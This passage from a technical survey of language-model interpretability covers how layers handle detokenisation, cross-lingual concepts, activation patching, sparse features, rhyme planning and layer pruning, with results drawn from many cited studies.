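The depth also varies with the model. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families. Models that encode relative positions with a method called RoPE, as Llama does, needed 1–5 layers, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed 5–10. Someone who wants to train other layers without changing detokenisation therefore can't reuse a layer number from another model. The method needs an intact word for comparison, so they tested only words that exist as single tokens, which excludes rare words and most names.

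*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, the last token of a multi-token word or name loses information about the individual tokens in early layers. The paper suggests that models learn an implicit vocabulary with entries for names like "Neil Young" and idioms like "break a leg". Detokenisation is also the first stage in Lad and colleagues' four-stage account.

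### Translations, sums and formulas

The three-stage account predicts that once the model has assembled words, its representations of sentences with the same meaning should converge, whatever their language. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* with 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-2 and Llama-3 were trained mostly on English, Baichuan-2 mostly on Chinese, and BLOOM on a mix with no dominant language. In all four, the representations of a sentence and its translation were more similar than those of unrelated sentences, and the difference was clearest in the middle layers.

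The logit lens showed no clear latent language in BLOOM's middle layers, where the closest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. Yet the model's internal states for translations of the same text still converged. A model can thus have a shared middle stage that is neither English nor any other language the lens can identify. In Baichuan-2, the lens showed the reverse of the Llama pattern, as English text passed through states closer to Chinese words.

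Wu and colleagues compared sentences like "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with logical formulas that state who sold what to whom. To separate meaning from shared words, they then swapped the two names in the formula, which keeps the same words but makes Evelyn the seller. Across 2,233 sentences, the hidden states were still closer to those of the correct formula than to those of the swapped one. BLOOM scored barely above chance on this test, so its similar hidden states for translations may reflect something shallower than meaning.

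They also changed the hidden states to see whether the shared space affects the output. A vector built from the English words "Good" and "Bad" shifted the sentiment of Llama-3's Spanish and Chinese text about as well as vectors built from words in those languages. (In the larger models that Schut and colleagues steered, English vectors had an advantage.)

In another test, the models had to complete sums such as "4=1+". Wu and colleagues added a vector to the hidden state to push the next number from 3 to 2. At the best strength, the models wrote 2 and then "+1" in over 90% of cases, which made the sum correct. Once "4=1+2" is in the text, a model can work out the missing 1 without the altered hidden state, though Wu and colleagues treat the correction as a change to the model's reasoning. They also intervened at layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3 and layer 30 of 32 in Llama-2, which is late for a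 test of a middle stage.

### A peak in intrinsic dimension

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues looked for the same transition without translations. They ran Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B on 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three text collections. They then estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last token's hidden states at each of the 32 layers.

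The dimension was in the tens, far below the 4,096 entries of each state, with a clear peak. In four of the five models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. OPT is the only one of the five without RoPE. It uses absolute positions, which were associated with slower detokenisation in Busigin and Pinter's comparison. This might be why its peak comes late, though one model is too few to tell.

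When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens, the dimension stayed low at every layer, so the peak depends on text that makes sense. The peak also grew during Pythia's training.

Probes became less accurate on surface properties, such as sentence length, as the dimension rose. Their accuracy on syntax and meaning reached or nearly reached its maximum within the peak. One of these syntax and meaning probes had to detect whether a random noun had replaced the original, as in "The people needed a sense of chalk and tranquility". Information about which words the sentence contained partly returned after the peak, perhaps because the model was preparing to choose an output word.

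An earlier peak was associated with better next-token prediction (the correlation between the peak's onset and the model's average next-token surprisal was 0.65). Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model that finishes analysing its input sooner has more layers left to refine its prediction. The correlation is weak support for this idea because it rests on 15 points from only five models, which also differ in their training data and design.

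### Better features before the last layer

If the last layers specialise in choosing the next word, their hidden states should be less useful for other tasks. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested this on 32 English tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions by topic, grouping research papers and finding duplicate questions. For each task, they represented texts using hidden states from one layer at a time. The models had between tens of millions and billions of parameters. They included Pythia and Llama-3, as well as BERT, which fills in missing words, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

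On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle. The comparison somewhat favours intermediate layers because it picks the best of many and compares it with a single fixed layer, but that is unlikely to explain a 16% gain.

Skean and colleagues attribute the pattern to training on next-token prediction. Four image models without this kind of training kept improving up to their last layer, while AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, peaked in the middle. BERT doesn't quite fit this explanation, because its intermediate layers did better than its last even though it isn't trained to predict the next token.

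Skean and colleagues also describe the middle layers as compressing information. This is compatible with the peak in dimension that Cheng and colleagues found, because the two groups measured different things. Skean and colleagues measured how widely the tokens of a single prompt spread out, and found that the spread dips in the middle of Pythia-410M. Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of many different texts. A layer can make the tokens within one text more alike and still distinguish texts from one another in more ways.

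### Facts that are readable before the model states them

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, studied at which layer a fact becomes available in several Llama models, using facts about 50 chemical elements. They worded prompts such as "The atomic number of Mg is" in 11 ways. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the number from the last token's hidden state.

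The probes already did well in the intermediate layers. But when Lei and Cooper applied the logit lens to Llama-3-8B, the token "12" entered the 50 most probable tokens only in much later layers. Simple words such as "and" appeared earlier. They conclude that the intermediate layers hold the fact and the later layers turn it into words.

Part of this delay may come from the tools, since Lei and Cooper fitted a new probe at every layer, whereas the lens always uses the unembedding, which can misread earlier states. Comparing prompts using only probes avoids this problem. After a question like "What is the group of Mg?", the model normally starts its answer with a word like "The". In the late layers, probes for the group (the element's column in the periodic table) did much worse on these questions than on prompts where the number comes next. The late layers seem to favour the next word over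 facts the model will need a few words later. The drop was larger in smaller models.

The probes also have a weakness, because each element appears in 11 prompts. Unless all 11 are kept together in either the training data or the test data, a probe can simply match magnesium to the number it was trained on. This is a less likely explanation for the results of a further experiment, in which Lei and Cooper constructed a hidden state for each element from its position in the periodic table and the hidden states of the other elements. They then inserted it at layer 20 of the 80 in Llama-3.1-70B. When they arranged the elements in a spiral, with the group as the angle and the atomic number as the height, the model's answer was within 2 of the right number for 70% of elements. When they scrambled the atomic numbers, this fell to 10%, about what random guessing would give. So a quarter of the way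 through its layers, the model has a representation of the elements that later layers can use.

### Information that the model does not use

High probe accuracy can mislead because the probe may have learned the task by itself, or because the hidden state may contain information that the model doesn't use.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for the first problem. They gave each word a fixed random label, so "cat" might always be class 17, and trained the same type of probe to predict these labels. The labels have no linguistic content, so a probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

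A linear probe on ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, and a small neural network did so with 97.3%. On the random labels they scored 71.2% and 92.8%, so their selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 and 4.5. The neural network's result is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, despite its slightly higher accuracy. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Descriptions of what each layer does often rest on differences in accuracy this small.

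A control has to account for the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in a given hidden state would succeed. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results outperformed their controls.

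Low selectivity isn't always caused by the probe, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74% on a control task with random labels, although other tests suggested it was selective. The control task only requires identifying the word a hidden state belongs to, and the hidden state already contains that information.

Testing whether the model uses the information requires removing it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's hidden states, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could predict words from its last hidden states. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Without any deletion, BERT's accuracy was 94%.

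| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% | 32% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% | 86% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 94% | 94% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could easily detect where phrases start, but BERT predicted words just as well after they removed that information. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property worsened BERT's predictions. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result only shows that word prediction no longer depends on them by the final layer.

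Their removal method is imprecise when a property has many classes. To remove information about 45 fine-grained parts of speech, it deleted 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 585 random dimensions was enough to cut accuracy to 56%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random deletions did more damage than this method's targeted ones in two of three cases. This did not happen with two more precise methods.

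The evidence on detokenisation and chemical elements includes interventions that changed the model's behaviour. The peak in intrinsic dimension has not yet been tested this way, but Cheng and colleagues propose removing layers inside and outside the peak to see what the model loses.

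## Moving hidden states between prompts to separate content from language

The logit-lens readings of Llama-2 did not establish whether the model determines the output language long before the target-language word appears in the upper layers. Activation patching can test this by moving a hidden state from one prompt to another and checking how the answer changes.

### How activation patching works

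Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure with four main steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the property of interest and match in everything else, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on one of them, the source prompt, and store its hidden states.
3. Run the model on the other, the target prompt, but overwrite the hidden state at one position and layer with the stored one. The later layers then work with the altered state.
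4. Check how far the output has moved towards the source prompt's answer, and repeat at other layers.

In symbols, step 3 is:

h_target(j) ← h_source(j)

The source prompt determines which kind of information the experiment tests for. If a state from the Louvre sentence changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", it carries information about the landmark. A state from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would test for language instead, because the landmark stays the same. Ablation can't separate landmark information from language information, since setting a state to zero removes everything in it.

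Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used pairs of prompts that differ in both language and content, so the model's answer shows which of the two has moved. Each prompt gave Llama-2-7B five translated words and a sixth to translate. In one example, the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the hidden state at the last position, just before the model answers, from the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time. The model has 32 layers, which they number from 0 to 31.

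| Layer of the copied state | Most probable answer | What the copied state supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 (lemon, in Chinese) | neither language nor concept |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) | the output language |
| 17–31 | "libro" (book, in Italian) | the output language and the concept |

Neither prompt asks for "lemon" in Italian. The model produces "limone" because the copied state already contains the instruction to answer in Italian, but not yet the word to translate. Later layers get that word by attending to the target prompt's earlier positions, which still contain the French word for "lemon".

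Unlike a probe, this test shows that the model uses the information about Italian. It doesn't show which layer produced that information, because a state at layer 16 contains everything that layers 0 to 15 added.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary two-layer circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Attention in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer combines the two words. Copying the neuron's output into a run on random words is enough to produce "Prize", even though computing that output required the attention step. Copying either component's output in the opposite direction, from the random-word run into the "Nobel Peace" run, breaks the answer. The first direction tests whether a state is sufficient for the answer, and the second tests whether it is necessary.

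### The output language comes before the concept

In Llama-2-7B, the last position thus carries the output language from about layer 12 onward and the concept from about layer 16 onward. The late layers seem to apply an output language that the model determined much earlier.

Dumas and colleagues also examined why copying had no effect before layer 12. They built source prompts with the same layout but labelled unrelated words as translations, so there was nothing to translate. Copying states from these prompts at layers 0–11 did no harm either. At the last position, the early layers apparently represent only that an answer belongs there. Any work they do to understand the word happens at the word's own position.

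The two steps are less distinct in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, where "limone"-type answers were less probable. The order can also look different in other tasks. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) patched states from English questions into questions in other languages, using XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion). Copying a state from "France's capital is" into the Spanish sentence for "The capital of Germany is" could make the model answer "Berlin" in English, so that state contained the output language but not yet the answer. States from slightly lower layers changed what the question asked for, for example from an official language to a capital, but not the output language.

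The results for factual questions and translation fit together fairly well. In both tasks, the output language reaches the last position before the specific answer does. Factual questions also involve a relation between the country and the answer, which arrives first. Fierro and colleagues present this as the reverse of the order in translation, because the content of the question arrives before the language.

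### Averaging a concept over several languages

Even if the model determines the output language first, it may not represent concepts independently of language. It could determine that the answer should be in Italian and then use a separate German-to-Italian route for each word. Dumas and colleagues designed a test whose results should differ depending on whether the model uses language-independent concepts or these separate routes.

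They first moved the concept without the language. They overwrote the states at the word to be translated, rather than the state at the last position, from a given layer up to the top. When they started at layer 15 or below, the model gave the Chinese word for "book", the combination missing from the first experiment.

They then replaced the copied states with averages. Five source prompts all asked for a translation of "book", but between different languages. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. Suppose each state is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part z_i. The average is then:

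z_C + (z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_4 + z_5) / 5

Averaging keeps the concept part at full strength while the language parts blur together. The correct Chinese word became more probable after averaging. If concept and language were inseparable, the average would be a mixture of five different things, and the model should translate it badly. Averaging over five prompts with the same two languages did not help, so the gain came from combining languages rather than from averaging itself. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama-2-70B and Aya-23-8B. Llama-2-7B could also define a word from an averaged state about as well as when asked about the word directly.

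This is strong evidence for a shared concept, at least for the simple, picturable nouns in the experiment. It doesn't show how close that concept is to English, because averaging the five states would also work if they were all biased towards the English word "book".

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 398 nouns on 26 snapshots of EuroLLM-1.7B taken during its training. Some of the copied states were averages over many language pairs, none of which included English, and others came from a prompt that just copied an English word. When the answer had to be in Chinese or Russian, the averages worked as well as the English states or better. The shared concepts in this model are therefore probably not just English words. They also appeared early in training.

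Native speakers who then checked the answers found that some of the apparent improvement was not better translation. The French word "avocat" means both "attorney" and "avocado". With an averaged state, the model switched from "avocado" to "attorney", the translation that the test expected. Most other languages have separate words for the two, so averaging removes the ambiguity. The model also stopped copying the French word "tour" and wrote "tower". Part of the gain that Dumas and colleagues measured may have a similar cause, although they accepted several translations for each word.

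### Four donor states for the same sentence

*Language Defaults Before Content*, by Qian and Scherrer, extends patching from single words to whole sentences. For each test case, they looked for a sentence that the model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, Gemma-3-4B might translate a sentence into English well from Hindi but badly from Kashmiri. They copied the state at the last position of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. They made this change only when the model generated its first token, so any later differences in the translation follow from it.

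If the translation improves, the copied state may have supplied the meaning of the sentence, or only a general signal such as "write English". To separate these, Qian and Scherrer compared four donor states:

- The matched donor comes from the good translation of the same sentence. It can carry both the content and general signals.
- The shuffled donor comes from the good translation of a different sentence. It can't supply the right content, so any benefit must come from a general signal. It can do damage, though, by bringing in the wrong content.
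- The mean donor is the average over all the good runs, which avoids the content of any one sentence. Averaging shortens vectors, so they rescaled it to the usual length. Otherwise a weak effect might just reflect a weak vector.
- The mean-difference donor is the average good state minus the average bad state. They added it to the existing state instead of replacing that state. It tests whether a single direction is enough when the model keeps its own information about the sentence.

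The experiments covered 22 pairs of translation directions. The main measure was chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.

### English, then content, then the target language

In six of the pairs, the good run translated into English and the bad run into another language. Below layer 15 of Gemma's 34 layers, patching raised the score against the English reference by less than 2 points. The gain was 6 to 8 points at layer 15 and 28 to 32 points at layer 16 with all four donors. The matched and shuffled donors both reached 28.5. The signal for English at this depth therefore doesn't depend on the sentence, and a single direction can carry it. Depending on the pair, 68–94% of the outputs switched to English.

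To isolate content, Qian and Scherrer used seven pairs in which both runs had the same target language. At layer 17, the matched donor raised the score by 1.8 points, while the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.4 and the mean donor by 0.3. The gap between the matched and shuffled donors grew from 0.4 points at layer 16 to 4.4 at layer 17. The matched donor's gain is small, but it makes sense that the wrong sentence lowers the score once the state contains content.

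A reading-comprehension test gave a much clearer result. It used four-option multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it stayed near 0.25, the level of random guessing. But the copied state comes from the last position, where the model is about to write the letter of its answer, so the state may simply contain that letter. The jump shows the layer at which the answer reaches that position, and the model could have understood the passage in earlier layers and at other positions.

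When the good run translated into a language other than English, the switch was less common and mostly began later, at layers 22–24. At most 44% of outputs changed from Khmer to Chinese. Patching almost always failed between closely related languages, with at most 12% of outputs changing from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian.

Qian and Scherrer found the same order in two other models. The numbers in brackets are relative depths.

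| Model | Layers | Default to English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 (0.47) | 17 (0.50) | 24 (0.71) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 (0.56) | 19 (0.59) | 28 (0.88) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 (0.41) | 14 (0.44) | 24 (0.75) |

In Llama, the change to English builds up over layers 10–13, and the matched donor already has a slight advantage at layer 13, so the first two stages are harder to separate than they appear in the table.

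The figures for the target language are the least certain. They come from the two pairs of sister languages, and each is based on the layer at which the output first switched, in the few cases where it did. The logit lens supports the figure for Gemma, since it showed the target language emerging at about the same layer.

This order seems to conflict with the results of Dumas and colleagues, who found that the output language is determined before the concept. But they transferred Italian, and Qian and Scherrer found that widely used languages in the Latin alphabet switch early, as English does, so Italian may belong to that group. The tasks also differ, since in one the model produces single words and in the other it produces sentences.

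Qian and Scherrer warn that their results show what information is available at the last position, not where the model computes it. A failed patch doesn't show that the information is missing either, because the information may be spread over several positions or layers. In the Nynorsk case, the later layers can still attend to the rest of the prompt, which names Nynorsk and contains five example translations into it. A developer whose model confuses Swedish with Nynorsk therefore can't conclude that they should train layer 24.

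### Sparse features for language

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a hidden state as the sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. If a few features determined the output language, a developer could change that language without moving whole hidden states.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that features tied to one language occur mostly in the middle and late layers. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that ablating two such features for a language, one layer at a time, worsened predictions much more for text in that language than for text in others. The size of the effect varied considerably between layers.

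Switching to a different language is harder. Qian and Scherrer selected three to seven language features per layer in Gemma-3-4B and checked them by hand. They added the English features, removed the other language's features, or did both. At most 5% of outputs were in English, the same as without any change, whereas copying the matched or mean donor produced English in 76–97% of outputs. The 50 most relevant features accounted for only about half of the direction that produces the switch at layers 15 and 16.

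For the sister languages, 50 features accounted for 91–95% of the direction that separates them at layers 24–25, but changing those features there didn't switch the language either. So a few features can describe most of the difference between two languages, yet changing them at the position where the researchers intervene may not affect which language the model uses.

They also checked when content becomes important by removing the features specific to individual sentences from the matched donor. This improved the score by 4.6 points at layer 16, but lowered it by 3.6 at layer 17 and by 18.5 at layer 28. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen features gave a lower score at every layer. This supports layer 17 as the point where the content of a sentence starts to matter at the last position.

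These feature results apply only to Gemma, because the autoencoders for Qwen and Llama reproduced the hidden states too poorly. Fidelity was 0.45–0.73 for Qwen and 0.26–0.55 for Llama, compared with 0.90–0.96 for Gemma.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) used a related tool in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. The tool approximates the feed-forward parts of a model with sparse features and traces how features in one layer affect later ones. The team trained 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters and found that features in the middle layers responded to several languages, while those in the early and late layers were more often specific to one. A model trained on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, without English, had the same pattern.

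In these models, features in the late layers strongly influenced the output language. When Harrasse and colleagues switched off the features for one language and added those for another, the correct word in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking. They usually had to change more features or adjust the strength of the intervention to make that word the top prediction. The late features mostly drew on information about language already present in early layers.

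### Swapping parts of a computation in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of tracing to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model with 30 million features and traced which features led to its answers. They then tested the results by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

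One case was the request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues found that they could change three parts of the computation separately:

- They replaced features for "antonym" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt. Claude then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. The replacement features needed about four to six times their normal strength to do this.
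- At the word "small", they replaced features for size with features for heat. Claude gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
- In the first few layers, at the last position, they replaced the features that indicate the language of the text. Claude gave the same answer in a different language.

The last swap fits the patching results in Llama-2, where information about the output language is present well before the late layers. The antonym features were in the middle layers, as the three-stage account predicts.

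English still has a special role in Claude. The shared features for "large" act more directly on English words, while answers in other languages depend more on additional features specific to one word in one language. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output. Qian and Scherrer later reached a similar conclusion about Gemma using a different method.

They also compared paragraphs with their translations and found that the same features were most often active for both versions in the middle layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, particularly between English and Chinese. But their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes, so the antonym case shows that Claude can separate content from language but not how often it does.

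### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In the experiments on translation and antonyms, the model was about to write its answer, but in a rhyming poem it may have to prepare a word several tokens in advance. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

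These features also affected words before the last one. They helped produce "like" in the phrase "like a starving rabbit", and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording to suit "habit". In 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In the poem about the carrot, changing the planned word worked only at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined.

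This complicates the idea that late layers decide the output. "Early" here means earlier in the text, not in a lower layer. The late layers may still turn a hidden state into the next token, but at the end of the line, that state already reflects a choice the model made several tokens earlier. Training that changes how the model processes a line break could therefore affect words much later in the text.

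Open models differ in whether they plan this way. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyme from the state at the line break. Ma and Rui then copied in states from a poem with a different rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, copying the state at the line break had almost no effect at any layer, but copying the state at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme. These two models have the rhyme information at the line break but don't seem to use it, and instead seem to draw on the earlier word when they generate the rhyme.

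Only Gemma-3-27B used the line break. Copying the state at the rhyme word was effective up to about layer 30. After that, its effect dropped sharply, and copying the state at the line break became more effective. At layer 33, copying the line-break state gave 63% of the new lines the other rhyme (95% confidence interval 48–78%). That figure comes from only five pairs of poems, but Ma and Rui saw the same shift in all five. They traced it mainly to five attention heads, units in the attention part that each move information separately. Copying only what these heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break gave 57% of lines the other rhyme.

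*What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar difference between two smaller models. In Gemma-2-9B, a feature at layer 20 for words that rhyme with "night" also becomes active at the line break, and steering there can change the rhyme. A comparable feature in Llama-3.1-8B does not become active at the line break, and steering there doesn't change the rhyme.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes another pattern in larger open models, which start the second line with little planning. About halfway through, features that mark the approaching end of the line become active, and attention brings in the rhyme from the end of the first line. These rhyme features stay active until the model writes a rhyming word.

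## Removing, swapping and repeating whole layers

Probes and patching show what a hidden state contains, but to find out whether a model needs a particular layer, researchers run the model without it. Whether the layer seems dispensable depends on how they score the damage, and the score alone doesn't reveal what the layer does. These limits apply to the widespread belief that the deep layers of a language model are mostly dispensable, which came from such experiments. If that belief is correct, a developer could retrain the deep layers with little risk to the model's other abilities.

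### Disturbing the stack and scoring the damage

Zero ablation sets a layer's update to zero, so the hidden state passes through unchanged (h(j) = h(j−1)). In an adjacent swap, every layer still runs, but two neighbouring layers switch order, so 1-2-3-4-5 becomes 1-2-4-3-5. Block pruning deletes several consecutive layers and connects the layer below the gap to the one above it. Researchers often follow it with "healing", a short round of fine-tuning that adapts the remaining layers to the gap.

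These interventions also change what the layers above add. Without layer 10, for example, layer 11 computes f_11(h(9)) instead of f_11(h(10)).

The simplest damage score is top-1 agreement, the share of positions at which the disturbed model still ranks the same token first. KL divergence compares the whole distributions. If p is the intact model's probability for a token and q the disturbed model's, the divergence in bits is:

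KL = sum over all tokens of p · log₂(p/q)

The two scores can conflict. Suppose the intact model gives "Seattle" 90% and "Portland" 10%, and the disturbed model gives them 60% and 40%. The top token stays the same, but the divergence is 0.33 bits. If the probabilities instead change from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the top token changes, although the divergence is only 0.001 bits.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) warns that this score depends heavily on the text, so researchers who use different texts remove different layers. Benchmarks measure whether the model can still do a task. The most common one in this research is MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions.

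### The first layer, the last layer and the rest

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Lee and colleagues removed and swapped each layer in turn in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy without retraining.

That range can't include the first layer, because removing or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The predictions spread over many tokens instead of settling on a wrong one. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as extending the embedding by converting token vectors into the form the other layers work with.

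Swapping two adjacent middle layers did less damage than removing one. A swap keeps both layers' updates, so whether a middle layer contributes seems to matter more than exactly when it does. Swapping the last layer with the one below it was about as harmful as disturbing the first layer in some models, but the GPT-2 models kept most of their predictions.

*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of removing all or part of the last layer of Llama-2-7B. The intact model had a perplexity of 7.60 on a sample of books. Removing the whole layer raised this to 13.37, removing only its feed-forward part raised it to 12.35, and removing only its attention raised it to 7.65. The paper concludes that the last feed-forward part effectively belongs to the step that turns hidden states into tokens.

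### Four stages instead of three

Lad and colleagues combined these results with probes, the logit lens and counts of certain neurons, and proposed four stages. They also used Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models to study the later stages.

| Stage | Proposed job | Main signs |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Join word-pieces and neighbouring words into units | Attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and removing layers does the most harm |
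| Feature engineering | Build features of meaning from the context | Probes for word meaning improve, but the logit lens shows no clear next token |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn these features into candidates for the next token | From about the midpoint, lens readings narrow, and neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens appear |
| Residual sharpening | Push down unlikely candidates | In the last few layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them |

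The evidence is stronger for some stages than for others. For the second stage, the probes predicted whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Their accuracy peaked near the middle layers, at only a little above 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Lad and colleagues also note that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

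The first two stages correspond fairly well to the early and middle layers of the three-stage account, but the accounts differ on where the model starts to form its output. In the layers of Llama-2-70B that Wendler and colleagues assigned to the middle stage, the lens already favours one word. By the criteria of Lad and colleagues, such layers are already forming a prediction. So one account describes much of the model's second half as working with concepts, and the other as choosing a token. Both descriptions could be true of the same hidden states. The four stages don't distinguish between languages, so they neither support nor contradict the idea that the middle layers share meanings across languages.

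The NeurIPS 2025 version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, presents the stages as a hypothesis and renames the last one "residual calibration". Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *Calibration Across Layers* (2025) gives the new name some support. In several open-weight models answering MMLU questions, the upper layers adjusted the model's confidence after it had settled on an answer. Shifting the hidden states along a single direction improved calibration without lowering accuracy. If some late layers mainly adjust confidence, top-1 agreement will understate their importance, because it doesn't measure confidence.

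### How deep layers came to look dispensable

The belief in dispensable deep layers rests largely on three papers from 2024. In one of them, Men and colleagues ranked layers by a score called Block Influence:

BI = 1 − average cosine between a layer's input and its output

ShortGPT scores each layer by how much it changes the direction of the hidden state. It deleted the lowest-scoring layers, which made up just over a quarter of Llama-2-7B, and did not retrain the model. The model's MMLU score fell only from 45.4% to 44.0%.

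In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) compared all blocks of consecutive layers of a given length and deleted the one with the smallest angle between the hidden state entering it and the one leaving it. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text to repair the damage. The MMLU accuracy of Llama-2 models stayed nearly flat until 45–55% of the layers were gone, then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came at about 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. The much simpler method of deleting the deepest layers but keeping the last one worked nearly as well after fine-tuning.

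*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) compared skipping the middle layers with running them in reverse order, in random order, or in parallel, where each layer reads the same input and the model averages the results. Most of the tests used Llama-2-7B. The three alternatives all lowered performance gradually and did less damage than skipping. Random order did less damage than reverse order, perhaps because it leaves some pairs of layers in their original sequence. Skipping had similar effects in the 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in order.

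Performance fell most in mathematics. In one word problem, the model with parallel layers set up the right multiplications but calculated them incorrectly, writing that 16.50 times 3 is 50.50. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends more on layer order than do tasks such as choosing a plausible ending for a sentence.

Part of the apparent redundancy comes from how transformers add up their updates. The hidden state grows longer as layers add to it, so an update of the same size turns it less. Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the hidden state. If the state has length 10, the cosine between input and output is 0.71 and BI is 0.29. If the state has length 100, the cosine is 0.995 and BI is 0.005, about 60 times smaller. The update might still contain what the unembedding needs to choose the right word. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) also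 attributes the similarity between layers to the architecture rather than to a fault in training.

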